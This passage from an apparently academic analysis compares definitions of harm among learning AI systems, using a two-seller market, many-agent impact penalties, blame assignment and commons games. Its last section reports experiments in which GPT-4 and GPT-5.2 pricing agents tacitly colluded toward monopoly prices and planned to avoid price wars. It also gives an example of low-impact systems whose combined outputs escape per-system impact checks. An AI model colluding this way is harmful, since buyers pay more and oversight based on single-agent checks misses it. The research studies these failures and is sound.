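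Balduzzi and colleagues point out that each firm's profit forecast assumes the other firms do not change, so the forecasts do not sum to the actual change in total profit when every firm moves. Each seller here expects its step to earn it an extra 0.0056. Together they expect to gain about 0.011, but they lose 0.0025.

*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Derek Parfit, also defended by Neil Feit, about when events harm someone together. A group of events harms someone, on this proposal, if it is the smallest group without which that person would have been better off. For seller 2, that group contains only seller 1's step, so the proposal doesn't count the two steps as harming seller 2 together, and it gives the same result as the ordinary counterfactual test. The proposal was meant for cases like the overloaded server, where either system's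 requests would have been enough. The paper argues that it fails there too, because the groups it picks out make no difference for the worse.

Simultaneous learning can also make the per-victim and counterfactual tests give different results on whether there was any harm. Suppose the sellers start at outputs of 0.2 and 0.1 and both take a step. Seller 2's profit rises from 0.07 to 0.0944, so it is better off than before. Without seller 1's step, seller 2's profit would have risen to 0.1024, so seller 1 harmed it by 0.008 relative to that alternative.

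Some philosophers prefer the comparison with the past. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a version of the causal account in which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off than they were. Perry also uses a historical baseline. However, a simple comparison of before and after can wrongly classify a helpful treatment as harmful. In an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a doctor gives a terminally ill patient the best available treatment, and the patient suffers more than before but less than they would have without it. Zhou's requirement that the event cause the decline may avoid this result, since the illness seems to be the cause.

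For learning systems, the historical baseline can also miss harm, because a system that is improving quickly can lose most of its potential gains to a rival without falling below its starting point.

### Immediate and lasting effects

The size of the harm also depends on how long one measures. Suppose both sellers are at the Nash equilibrium when an accident raises seller 1's output by 0.01, and both then keep learning with a step size of 0.1. Seller 2 loses 0.0033 in profit in the first round and about 0.022 in total before the market settles. Its long-run profit doesn't change, because both outputs return to 1/3.

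The total depends on what seller 1 does next. Lindner and colleagues criticize impact measures that estimate delayed effects by assuming the system will do nothing after its current action. For example, such a measure would evaluate a jump as if the system would do nothing to land. They suggest assuming instead that the system will follow its current policy. For a learning system, this is still only an approximation, because the policy will change.

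Research on training one network for several tasks gives mixed evidence on whether immediate conflict predicts lasting harm. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) varied which other tasks a network learned alongside a target task. More conflict was associated with worse optimization, including a more sharply curved loss, but had little or no correlation with how well the network did on new data. The benefit or damage from joint training appeared within a few epochs, even when the networks being compared had the same training loss.

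*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) found a much stronger relationship in networks trained to predict properties of molecules. Pairs of tasks with more similar gradients gained more from joint training, with a correlation of 0.71. Pairs with a similarity above 0.05 improved by 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 got 1.8% worse.

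Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients are informative only if the tasks share enough training examples. In their experiments, the gradients were a poor guide to how two tasks were related when the tasks shared less than 30% of their molecules, but were reliable above 40%. Too little overlap could explain some of the earlier negative results, but probably not all of them, because some of the datasets that Mueller and colleagues used have the same images for every task. Zhang and Cheng also averaged the gradients over the last fifth of training, and an average over many steps may predict lasting effects better than any single step. Both studies concern tasks that share a network, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that share an environment.

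### Ordinary competition

Competition is a useful test because it regularly sets rivals back, yet few people consider it wrong. Suppose seller 2 has a monopoly, producing 1/2 and earning 1/4. Seller 1 then enters, and both learn until each produces 1/3. Seller 2's profit falls to 1/9.

Most of the tests count seller 1's entry as harm to seller 2. When seller 1 enters, its own gradient is 1/2 and its cross-gradient is −1/2, so its first step conflicts with seller 2's interests. By the end, seller 2's actual and attainable profits have both fallen by 5/36, which seller 2 would have kept if seller 1 had stayed out. The Pareto test doesn't count the entry as harm, but only because seller 1 gained. Theft wouldn't count as harm under this test either, because the thief gains.

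These tests also can't distinguish competition from sabotage. If seller 1 damaged seller 2's machines and thereby cut seller 2's profit by 5/36, the per-victim and counterfactual tests would give the same harm as they do for entry. The two cases differ in how seller 1 caused the loss and whether it had a right to, but V_2 includes neither factor.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts changes in a rival's revenue among the externalities of an AI agent's purchases, along with effects such as added risk to workers. It names liability and regulation as the usual remedies. But making an agent pay for all the revenue its rivals lose would punish it for competing well. If seller 1 had to pay for seller 2's loss, for example, it would owe 5/36 but earn only 4/36, so it would stay out of the market. Economists call effects that work only through prices pecuniary externalities,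 and usually treat them differently from pollution or damaged machines.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues includes a default utility, so it can treat competition differently. If seller 2 could reasonably expect only the competitive-market profit of 1/9, entry has not pushed it below the default and so does not harm it. If seller 2 holds an exclusive licence, the default is 1/4 and entry does harm it. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Batman keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. This does not harm Robin unless he is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received a new set every season.

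Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, since it lets two parties see that they disagree about the default rather than the facts. But it also requires someone to decide what seller 2 is entitled to expect before judging whether it was harmed, which brings back some of the judgement about rights that Perry wanted to keep out of the definition of harm. Alternatively, we can say that competition harms seller 2 without wronging it. This keeps the measurement simpler, but the resulting measure shouldn't be used directly as a penalty in training or to set damages.

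### The results compared

The table gives seller 1's harm to seller 2 under seven definitions, with the baseline in brackets. In the first case, only seller 1 takes a step, from outputs of 0.2 and 0.4. In the second, both sellers are at the Nash equilibrium. In the third, seller 1 expands while seller 2's factory is closed. In the fourth, both sellers take a step from the joint-profit point. In the fifth, seller 1 enters a market where seller 2 has a monopoly. All steps have size 0.1.

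| Definition | Seller 1 steps alone | Equilibrium | Seller 2 closed | Both step | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient conflict | 0.008 (no step) | none (no step) | none (no step) | 0.0063 (neither steps) | 0.025 in the first step (no step) |
| Damage to learning | none (no step) | none (no step) | none while frozen (no step) | 0.0008 (seller 1 skips its step) | none (no entry) |
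| Pareto-worsening | none (before) | none (before) | none (before) | harm by the pair (before) | none (before) |
| Per-victim | 0.008 (before) | none (before) | none (before) | 0.0013 (before) | 0.139 (before) |
| Attainable utility | 0.0079 (before) | 0.139 (seller 1 absent) | 0.0181 (before) | 0.0092 (before) | 0.139 (before) |
| Counterfactual | 0.008 (no step) | 0.139 (seller 1 absent) | none (no step) | 0.0069 (seller 1 skips its step) | 0.139 (no entry) |
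| Causal, with a default utility | harm (default 0.16) | none (default 1/9) | none (any default) | harm (default 1/8) | none (default 1/9) |

Much of the table depends on which baseline each definition uses and what it measures against that baseline. At the equilibrium, the definitions differ mainly in their baselines, and the per-victim test would also give 0.139 if it compared the equilibrium with a market without seller 1. When seller 2 is closed, the baselines are effectively the same, and the definitions differ in whether they measure what seller 2 earns or what it could earn.

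When both sellers step, the per-victim figure is low because it includes the effect of seller 2's own step, which the counterfactual figure removes. In the entry case, the causal definition differs from the counterfactual one only because of its assumption about what seller 2 could expect.

### One definition or several

Ben Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, argues that whether an act harmed someone must have a definite answer, because people rely on such answers in tort law and everyday life. The same could be said of AI systems. Without a standard definition, a company can choose whichever baseline makes its system look harmless.

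Eggleston defends the counterfactual account of harm, which he calls the standard one. He considers two ways of imagining the world without the act, one in which the agent is there but does nothing and one in which the agent isn't there at all. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the two can give opposite answers, so at most one can be correct.

In Norcross's example, a victim will suffer terrible pain if nobody presses any of the 100 buttons on a panel. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, lower-numbered buttons reduce it further, and button 0 prevents it. An agent presses 99, which benefits the victim compared with doing nothing. But suppose a bystander saw the agent at the controls and left, and would have pressed 0 if the agent had not been there. Compared with the agent's absence, pressing 99 does the victim great harm.

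The same problem can arise in the market. Suppose there are only two licences to sell, and a third seller is waiting for one. If seller 1 kept its licence but produced nothing, seller 2 would earn 1/4 instead of 1/9, so seller 1's output causes harm of 5/36. If seller 1 had never applied, the third seller would have taken its place and produced 1/3. Seller 2 would still earn 1/9, so by that comparison seller 1 does no harm.

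A third option is to ask what the agent would most likely have done instead, which is close to Hanna's closest possible world. Eggleston and Norcross both reject it. In an example of Norcross's that Eggleston recounts, a violent basketball coach chokes someone and would otherwise have attacked her more brutally, so the choking counts as a benefit. A learning system could get the same undeserved credit, and would get more of it the more aggressive its usual policy was. If seller 1 usually produces 0.6 but one day produces 0.5, while seller 2 produces 1/4, then under this baseline seller 1 benefits seller 2 by 0.025.

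Norcross concludes that no single alternative is always the right one to compare an act with, and that the right one depends on the conversation. A father who leaves his son half his estate harms him compared with writing no will, which would have left the son everything, but benefits him compared with disinheriting him. Eggleston objects that on this view, someone could truthfully say that an act wasn't harmful but that they were right to call it harmful yesterday. Norcross answers that words such as "here" and "polite" also depend on context without causing much confusion.

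Norcross's view fits people talking to each other better than software, since a training run has no conversation to settle the baseline. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, considers it difficult to specify the context and the appropriate alternative, and proposes a form of contrastivism, in which claims about harm compare an act with a particular alternative. "Seller 1 harms seller 2" is then incomplete until it specifies the act and the alternative, as in "Seller 1 harms seller 2 by 5/36 by producing 1/3 rather than nothing," which anyone with the profit functions can check.

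This approach is more convincing for learning systems. An engineer deciding whether to allow an update needs to know what happens without the update, whereas a regulator deciding whether to admit a system to a market needs to know what happens without the system. Neither comparison is wrong. Eggleston's concern about definite answers still matters, but fixing the baseline for each purpose before the results are known can address it. A court or a safety rule can require one comparison without implying that it captures all harm.

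Stating the baseline does not solve every problem, because baselines can shift. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis, with the following results:

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Resistance to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
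| Resistance to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Similarly, engineers who compare each version of a system only with the previous one could approve a series of updates that leaves most of the affected parties worse off than under the original version.

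Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a fall in expected utility, which can't produce such a cycle. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Richens and colleagues' formula weights each loss by its size, so it also avoids the cycle if a change is acceptable whenever its expected benefit at least equals its expected harm. Under either rule, a series of approved updates can't lower the average, but it can still leave most parties worse off if a few gain a lot.

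## From two systems to many

When only two systems learn together, any harm to one that it didn't cause itself came from the other. With hundreds of systems, each may harm each of the others too little for a pairwise test to detect, even though the total harm is large. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which web crawlers gathering training data for language models competed to download files from small code-hosting sites. Their combined traffic accidentally knocked some of the sites offline, as a deliberate attack might have done.

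### The market with n sellers

The two-seller market extends to n sellers. If their total output is Q, the price is 1 − Q and seller i's own gradient is 1 − Q − q_i. At the Nash equilibrium every own gradient is zero, so each seller produces 1/(n + 1) and the price is also 1/(n + 1).

At the margin, an extra unit from one seller costs each rival an amount equal to that rival's output, which is 1/(n + 1). The total marginal cost to the n − 1 rivals is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1).

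| Sellers | Marginal cost to each rival | Marginal cost to all rivals | Combined profit of all sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.090 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

In every row, the sellers could together earn at most 0.25. Suppose a regulator flags any seller whose extra output costs some rival more than 0.05 per unit. The regulator would flag the sellers in a market of 9 but none in a market of 99, although each of the 99 does more harm in total.

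Expressing each loss as a share of the rival's profit helps only under some baselines. If one seller stopped producing and the others kept their outputs the same, every rival's profit would double, no matter how many sellers there were. But the others would expand their output, so in a market of 99 sellers, each rival's profit would rise by only 2%, which is easy to overlook. The 98 small gains would still total about twice what the departed seller had been earning.

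Impact penalties can miss the same kind of harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes penalizing an AI system for differences between the actual world and one in which it was never switched on. In the market of 99, switching off one seller would raise the price only from 0.0100 to 0.0101 once the others had adjusted, so every seller would count as low-impact. Yet the price would be 0.50 if all 99 had held back to the joint-profit point.

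Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. They suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do, but describe this as a patch rather than a general solution.

Indifference can also create joint effects, as an example from Armstrong and Levinstein shows. Two AI systems each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. But both systems are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get a useful result from very cautious systems. The same reasoning would seem to permit two outputs that are dangerous only in combination.

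### What each definition costs

The definitions also differ in how much work they take as the number of systems grows.

| Definition | Calculations for n systems | With 100 systems | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient conflict | n(n − 1) cross-gradients | 9,900 | Parameters and everyone's rewards |
| Pareto-worsening and per-victim | n value comparisons | 100 | Everyone's rewards |
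| Counterfactual | One rerun without each system | 100 | A simulator or saved states |
| Clarke payment | One optimization of the others' welfare per system | 100 | Everyone's value for every outcome |
| Attainable utility | One optimal value function per affected party | 100 | Everyone's reward function and a way to train on it |
| Exact Shapley shares | Up to 2ⁿ coalitions | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | The result for every coalition |

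Some of these calculations are harder than others. A value comparison takes a few episodes before and after a change. It shows who lost but not who caused the loss. Computing an optimal value function can take a whole training run, and the result goes out of date when the other systems change their policies. For the Clarke payment, Ng and colleagues treat every combination of the agents' actions as a possible outcome. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations, and an exhaustive search would go through them all for each agent's payment.

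Some estimates take less computation, though most lose some detail. Engineers can add up the other systems' values before calculating a gradient, which takes 100 gradients instead of 9,900 but no longer shows which system is losing. They can approximate Shapley shares by sampling random orders of arrival instead of trying them all. If the systems are identical, as in the market, only the size of a coalition matters, which leaves 101 cases to check.

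Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, prove that their causal definition of harm is intractable to compute in the worst case, where the running time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ordinary test of what would have happened without the act is feasible, and they think it is often enough. They also expect symmetry between the affected parties to make large policy decisions easier to analyse than the worst case.

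Many AI systems run on closed models, which testers can study only through their outputs. Testers therefore can't compute cross-gradients or anything else that requires the models' parameters. They can still compare values if the affected parties report their rewards, and they can rerun the systems with one removed or its instructions changed. For attainable utility, they can get only a lower bound, which is the best result among the strategies they tried.

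Willis and colleagues found a way to test closed models in large groups. They ask a model to describe a strategy in words, then turn the description into a short program. Developers can read the program, reject it if it looks dangerous, or run hundreds of copies without querying the model again. But a model choosing its moves one at a time might behave differently from the program it wrote.

### Estimating the total from a system's own results

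A system can estimate how much it loses from the others' learning without examining any of them. It uses its own gradient to predict what its next step will gain if nobody else changes, then subtracts what it actually gains. Any shortfall comes mostly from the others. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market start at the joint-profit point and learn with a step size of 0.01. Seller 2 expects to gain 0.000625 but loses 0.0000125, so it attributes a loss of 0.0006375 to seller 1. The true figure is 0.000625. The same method works with more sellers if the steps are small enough, but it can't show which of them caused the loss.

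Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, use a similar comparison to lower the price of anarchy during learning. The ordinary price of anarchy requires finding the worst equilibrium and the best outcome in the whole game, which is intractable in general. Their local version considers only the short line from the agents' present strategies to the ones they will have after the next step. If f_i is agent i's loss, the agent's own estimate of the local price of anarchy is at most about

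1 + Δt · max(0, d(log f_i)/dt + ‖∇_i f_i‖² / (μ · f_i)),

where Δt is the step size, ∇_i f_i is the agent's own gradient and μ is a constant that the designer sets. The group's local price of anarchy is at most the largest of these figures.

The first term inside the brackets is how fast the agent's loss is actually changing, and the second is how fast its own learning should be reducing that loss, both as fractions of the loss. When μ is 1, their sum equals the damage from the other agents' learning. The bound is therefore closely related to gradient conflict, but it covers all the other agents at once.

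D3C agents lower the bound by changing their objectives. Each agent divides its loss into shares, keeps one and assigns the rest to other agents. Every agent then tries to reduce the sum of the shares it holds. The shares of each loss add up to 1, so the total loss in the game stays the same. Agents start by keeping 99% of their own losses. An agent keeps its shares fixed while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises.

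Calculating the best change exactly requires differentiating through the other agents' losses, which doesn't scale. In the version that takes less computation, an agent makes a random change to its shares, keeps it for a while, and moves in the opposite direction if its loss went up. The agents then have to share only their rewards.

Gemp and colleagues tested the exact version on a small road network with four drivers. Each trip took 65 minutes until a new shortcut opened. The shortcut was always faster for any single driver, so all four took it and their trips grew to 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone slower. Ordinary gradient learners ended up with 80-minute trips, while D3C drivers came close to the best possible average. In a ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, selfish learning has a price of anarchy of 10/9, and D3C reduced it to 1.

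The version that needs less computation also worked in three games with neural-network or simpler learned policies. In Coins, the two agents earned nearly as much as fully cooperative agents, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while. In Cleanup, five D3C agents earned more than selfish learners, both in total and individually. Agents trained directly on the group's total reward always settled into fixed roles, in which three ate apples while two cleaned the river and earned nothing. The D3C agents took turns, so all five earned something.

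The n-seller market shows how much more sharing a large group may need. If each of two sellers keeps half of its profit and assigns the other half to its rival, both do best at the joint-profit point. If each of 99 sellers keeps half and divides the rest equally among the others, their total output drops only from 0.990 to 0.980. Their combined profit roughly doubles to 0.019, far below the maximum of 0.25. To reach the joint-profit point, each would have to keep only 1/99 of its own profit.

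It is unknown whether D3C would find such an even division, since Gemp and colleagues tested at most ten agents and left very large populations to later work. D3C also relies on agents to report their rewards honestly. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that no mechanism can simultaneously be fully efficient, balance its budget, attract self-interested participants and make the resulting behaviour an equilibrium. Of these four properties, D3C guarantees only a balanced budget.

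### Accounts that add up

In a smooth market, the design that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, the behaviour of a large group is easier to work out from its members. System i's value has the form

V_i = f_i(θ_i) + Σ_j g_ij(θ_i, θ_j), with g_ij + g_ji = 0 for every pair.

The first part depends only on system i. The second covers its interactions with each of the other systems, where one system gains what the other loses.

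Balduzzi and colleagues track each system's forecast, the gain it predicts from its next step if the others stay still. These forecasts don't add up to the actual change in total value, but in a smooth market the change in the total forecast equals the sum of the changes that the systems predict from their own steps. This is because system i's step affects system j's forecast by exactly as much as j's step affects i's, but in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel.

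An observer can therefore follow n forecasts instead of n(n − 1) interactions. If every system forecasts diminishing gains from its own learning, the total forecast must shrink, and learning settles even when the systems learn at different speeds. The proof assumes continuous learning, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that learning in separate steps needs a more careful analysis.

The n-seller market is not a smooth market, because the interaction between any two sellers costs each of them q_i · q_j. When all outputs are equal, the total forecast shrinks (n + 1)/2 times as fast as the sellers expect. With 99 sellers this is 50 times as fast, so sellers who learn in separate steps can badly overshoot. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 0.1(n + 1). For two sellers this factor is 0.7, so their outputs settle steadily. With more than 19 sellers,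 the outputs swing back and forth by growing amounts. No pair of sellers would have this problem alone, so testing one pair at a time would find no damage to learning.

Balanced accounts make a group's behaviour more predictable, but not harmless. A system in a smooth market can still lose heavily to the others, and its losses appear in the accounts as their gains.

### When the sum misleads

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that the sum of the harms to each party can be a poor guide. They define the amount of harm to one party as the gap between the utility it got and either its default utility or the utility it would have got under the alternative, whichever is lower.

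Adding up harm has one advantage over adding up welfare. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy passer-by. More people would survive if it did. But if the default for all six people is their present state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving the passer-by alone harms nobody.

But the sum doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would object much more if all 1,000 belonged to a poor minority than if they were chosen at random. In the market, when one seller among 99 expands, its 98 rivals each lose 0.01 per unit. If a single rival lost 0.98 instead, the total would be the same, but that rival might go out of business.

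To account for this, they add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm within some group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. The groups must be listed before anyone evaluates the policy. If the list includes every individual, checking the worst-off one is enough to find any violation, so the rule adds little work even in a large population. But if every available policy harms some listed group disproportionately, every policy receives the same penalty and the comparison again depends only on the plain sum.

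Small probabilities cause a different problem. Norcross compared one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. He argued that people rank these in a cycle, considering the death worse than the headaches, the headaches worse than the risk, and the risk worse than the death. Beckers and colleagues reply that his examples involve two kinds of risk. One is driving to a shop for headache pills, a familiar danger that most people treat as zero. The other is poisonous gas threatening a city, where people give the same probability far more weight. Weighting each probability before adding up the harm removes the cycle.

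This explains people's reactions quite well, but it is risky as a rule for judging AI systems. Both stories involve about five expected deaths. If a regulator assessed systems one at a time and rounded each one-in-a-million risk down to zero, it could approve a thousand systems and expose everyone to a combined risk of about one in a thousand. Beckers and colleagues say that policymakers must consider how people ought to weigh risks as well as how they do.

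### Dividing the blame

Reducing a joint harm usually requires knowing which systems to change. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) listed how to identify those systems as an open question. Feedback may show that the systems' combined actions did damage without showing which system's actions were responsible.

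Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied robots that cause no harm alone. In a warehouse, for example, one robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor is no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty R for each situation. An algorithm called RECON then considers how low each robot could have made the penalty by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot i's score is

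b_i = ½ · (R_max + R − the lowest penalty robot i could have produced),

where R_max is the highest penalty possible in any situation. RECON divides R among the robots in proportion to their scores. The robots then plan their routes again, putting their own tasks first and avoiding blame where they can.

In simulations, RECON and two extensions of it reduced side effects more than the other methods did, even when only half of the robots changed their policies. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. With 100 robots, the warehouse problem took about 12 minutes, compared with 10 for the simpler "difference reward", which penalizes each robot only for the difference it makes. A simulated kitchen took over three hours.

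Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tried an extended version on two real robots. The robots were in harmful situations 10% of the time, compared with 40% without correction and 39% under the difference reward. A version of the considerate agent from *Be Considerate* did worse than no correction, at 47%, because splitting the penalty made each robot less cautious.

RECON's scores are better for ranking robots than for measuring harm. Suppose three robots share a corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small shelf that obstructs nobody, and the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the number of large shelves. RECON assigns about 36% of the blame to each robot with a large shelf and 28% to the third. The third robot gets blamed because RECON adds R_max, the highest possible penalty (here, the penalty for three large shelves), to every robot's score. The Shapley value would assign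 half the blame to each of the first two robots and none to the third.

This gets worse in larger groups. If 50 robots out of 100 carried large shelves, the formula would assign each of them less than 1% more blame than each of the others. The ranking would still be right, which is enough for choosing whose policy to change first, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian did, but the blame scores would be a poor basis for charging the robots' owners. RECON also assumes that the monitor already knows which situations are harmful and that no robot's task reward depends on the others, so it doesn't cover competing sellers.

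### Populations of language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models have tested how large groups share a resource. In one game by Willis and colleagues, n agents harvest a stock that starts at 4n units. In each round, a restrained agent takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy agent takes twice as much. If all the agents show restraint, the stock grows back completely. If all are greedy in the same round, they use it up and it never recovers.

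The harm follows the same pattern as in the market. In a group of 4, one greedy agent gains 2 units in the first round and makes each of the others lose 0.31 units in the next. In a group of 256, it gains the same 2 units and makes each of the others lose only 0.004. The others lose about 1 unit in total in that round in both groups. But the greedy agent bears a quarter of the damage in the small group and only 1/256 in the large one, so it has less reason to hold back in the large group.

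Willis and colleagues had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write 9,216 strategies for this game and two others. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half asked for a selfish one. Each agent could see how many others had cooperated in the last round but not which ones, which made it hard to punish a particular offender. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low.

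These results are evidence about where imitation leads, but they are not a forecast. The models were small and ran with little reasoning effort, and the users could copy each other but had no way to agree on rules. The results also measure total welfare, so they don't show how the losses were distributed. The three models differed substantially in how well their strategies did together, which suggests that developers have some control over the outcome.

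Groups in which the models choose every move themselves have had similar trouble. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in an earlier test called GovSim, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. The paper adds a baseline by calculating what a planner in charge of the whole group would do. This shows whether the resource could have lasted, and therefore whether the agents' choices or the environment caused the failure.

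Restraint doesn't always help, though. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared how long societies of language-model agents survived when their instructions made them altruistic, selfish or a mixture. With larger models, the altruistic societies did better. With smaller models, the selfish societies often lasted longer, because the altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

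## Harm to people who do not learn

Most people affected by AI systems don't learn in the sense used so far. A shopper, for example, has no gradient and no parameters that anyone could write down. Most of the definitions still apply to them, because they require only that a person has something at stake. If V_person measures how well a person's interests are met, the cross-gradient ∇_θi V_person exists even though the person has no parameters. The per-victim and counterfactual tests compare two values of V_person, and attainable utility requires only the person's options. The Pareto test also covers people if someone includes them among the parties.

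Unlike the other measures of harm, damage to learning is always zero for someone who never updates, however badly they fare, because its formula contains the affected party's own gradient.

The hard part is knowing V_person. Engineers can't look it up as they can a system's reward function, because nobody has written it down, and a person's choices reveal only some of what they care about. Markets are an easier case, because what people will pay shows roughly what a product is worth to them.

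### The buyers in the two-seller market

The price formula, 1 − q1 − q2, implies many buyers. Suppose each wants one small unit, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If the sellers bring a total of Q to market, the price settles at 1 − Q, where buyers want exactly Q. Each buyer who pays this price gains the difference between what the unit is worth to them and the price. Their total gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is Q²/2.

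| | Nash equilibrium | Joint-profit point | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 1/3 | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| Each seller's profit | 1/9 | 1/8 | +1/72 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2/9 | 1/8 | −7/72 |
| Total | 4/9 | 3/8 | −5/72 |

When the sellers move from the equilibrium to the joint-profit point, each gains 1/72 and the buyers together lose 7/72. People who still buy lose 6/72 because they pay 1/2 instead of 1/3. People who would have bought at 1/3 but not at 1/2 lose the other 1/72.

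AI sellers that follow a rule not to harm each other therefore act as a cartel. Several methods from earlier sections, including AgA, the tax on output and the mutual promise not to produce more than 1/4, hold the sellers at the output that maximizes their joint profit, so buyers pay higher prices.

The gradient test gives opposite signs for the buyers and seller 2. The buyers' cross-gradient is Q, because an extra unit from either seller lowers the price of everything they buy. At the joint-profit point, Q is 1/2 and seller 1's own gradient is 1/4, so the product is +1/8. The product for seller 2 was −1/16, so seller 1's learning step helps the buyers twice as much as it harms seller 2.

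Counting buyers also reverses the change in output needed to reach the highest total. The sellers' total is highest if output falls from its equilibrium level of 2/3 to 1/2, but total welfare including buyers is highest if output rises to 1 and the sellers give it away (production costs nothing here). Maximum welfare is then 1/2 and the equilibrium provides 4/9, so the price of anarchy is 9/8, the same as for the sellers alone.

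In the market with 99 sellers, the sellers' losses, which no pairwise test could detect, benefit the buyers. If all 99 cut output to the level that maximizes their joint profit, their combined profit would rise from about 0.01 to 0.25, and the buyers would lose about 0.37.

### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Researchers disagree about whether AI sellers reach such prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on language models. In each of 300 periods, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms, one copy per firm. They saw up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales and profits, but they didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was a computer. They could communicate only through prices. After each period, each copy wrote down plans and insights to use in the next.

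Each model had instructions to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and the other included a reminder that a seller who prices below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the version that emphasized profit brought the sellers close to monopoly profits.

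Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 at the Nash equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist. They don't report the buyers' losses, but the demand formula implies that a full move from 1.47 to 1.92 would raise the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per period and cost buyers about 39.

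Prices may have stayed high because the models planned to avoid price wars. In their written plans, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its prices then rose substantially. The models also tended to retaliate against a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods.

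Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that this depends on the sellers being alike. They ran a similar pricing game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how far ahead they instructed each agent to plan and how much of its rivals' price history it could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient language models | 22% |
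| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that has stopped | 2% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted despite differences in product quality and instructions, whereas Keppo and colleagues varied patience and data. A difference in model size even seemed to help collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Weaker collusion can still hurt buyers. In the two-seller market, a price 7% above the equilibrium would cost them about 7% of their surplus.

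In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, whether prices were high or low depended on how the models were connected to the market. The sellers offered identical goods, so the cheaper one took every sale. Models that set a price each period from the raw price history kept prices high against each other. Models that saw a summary and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competition. An auditor who read only the instructions could miss this effect.

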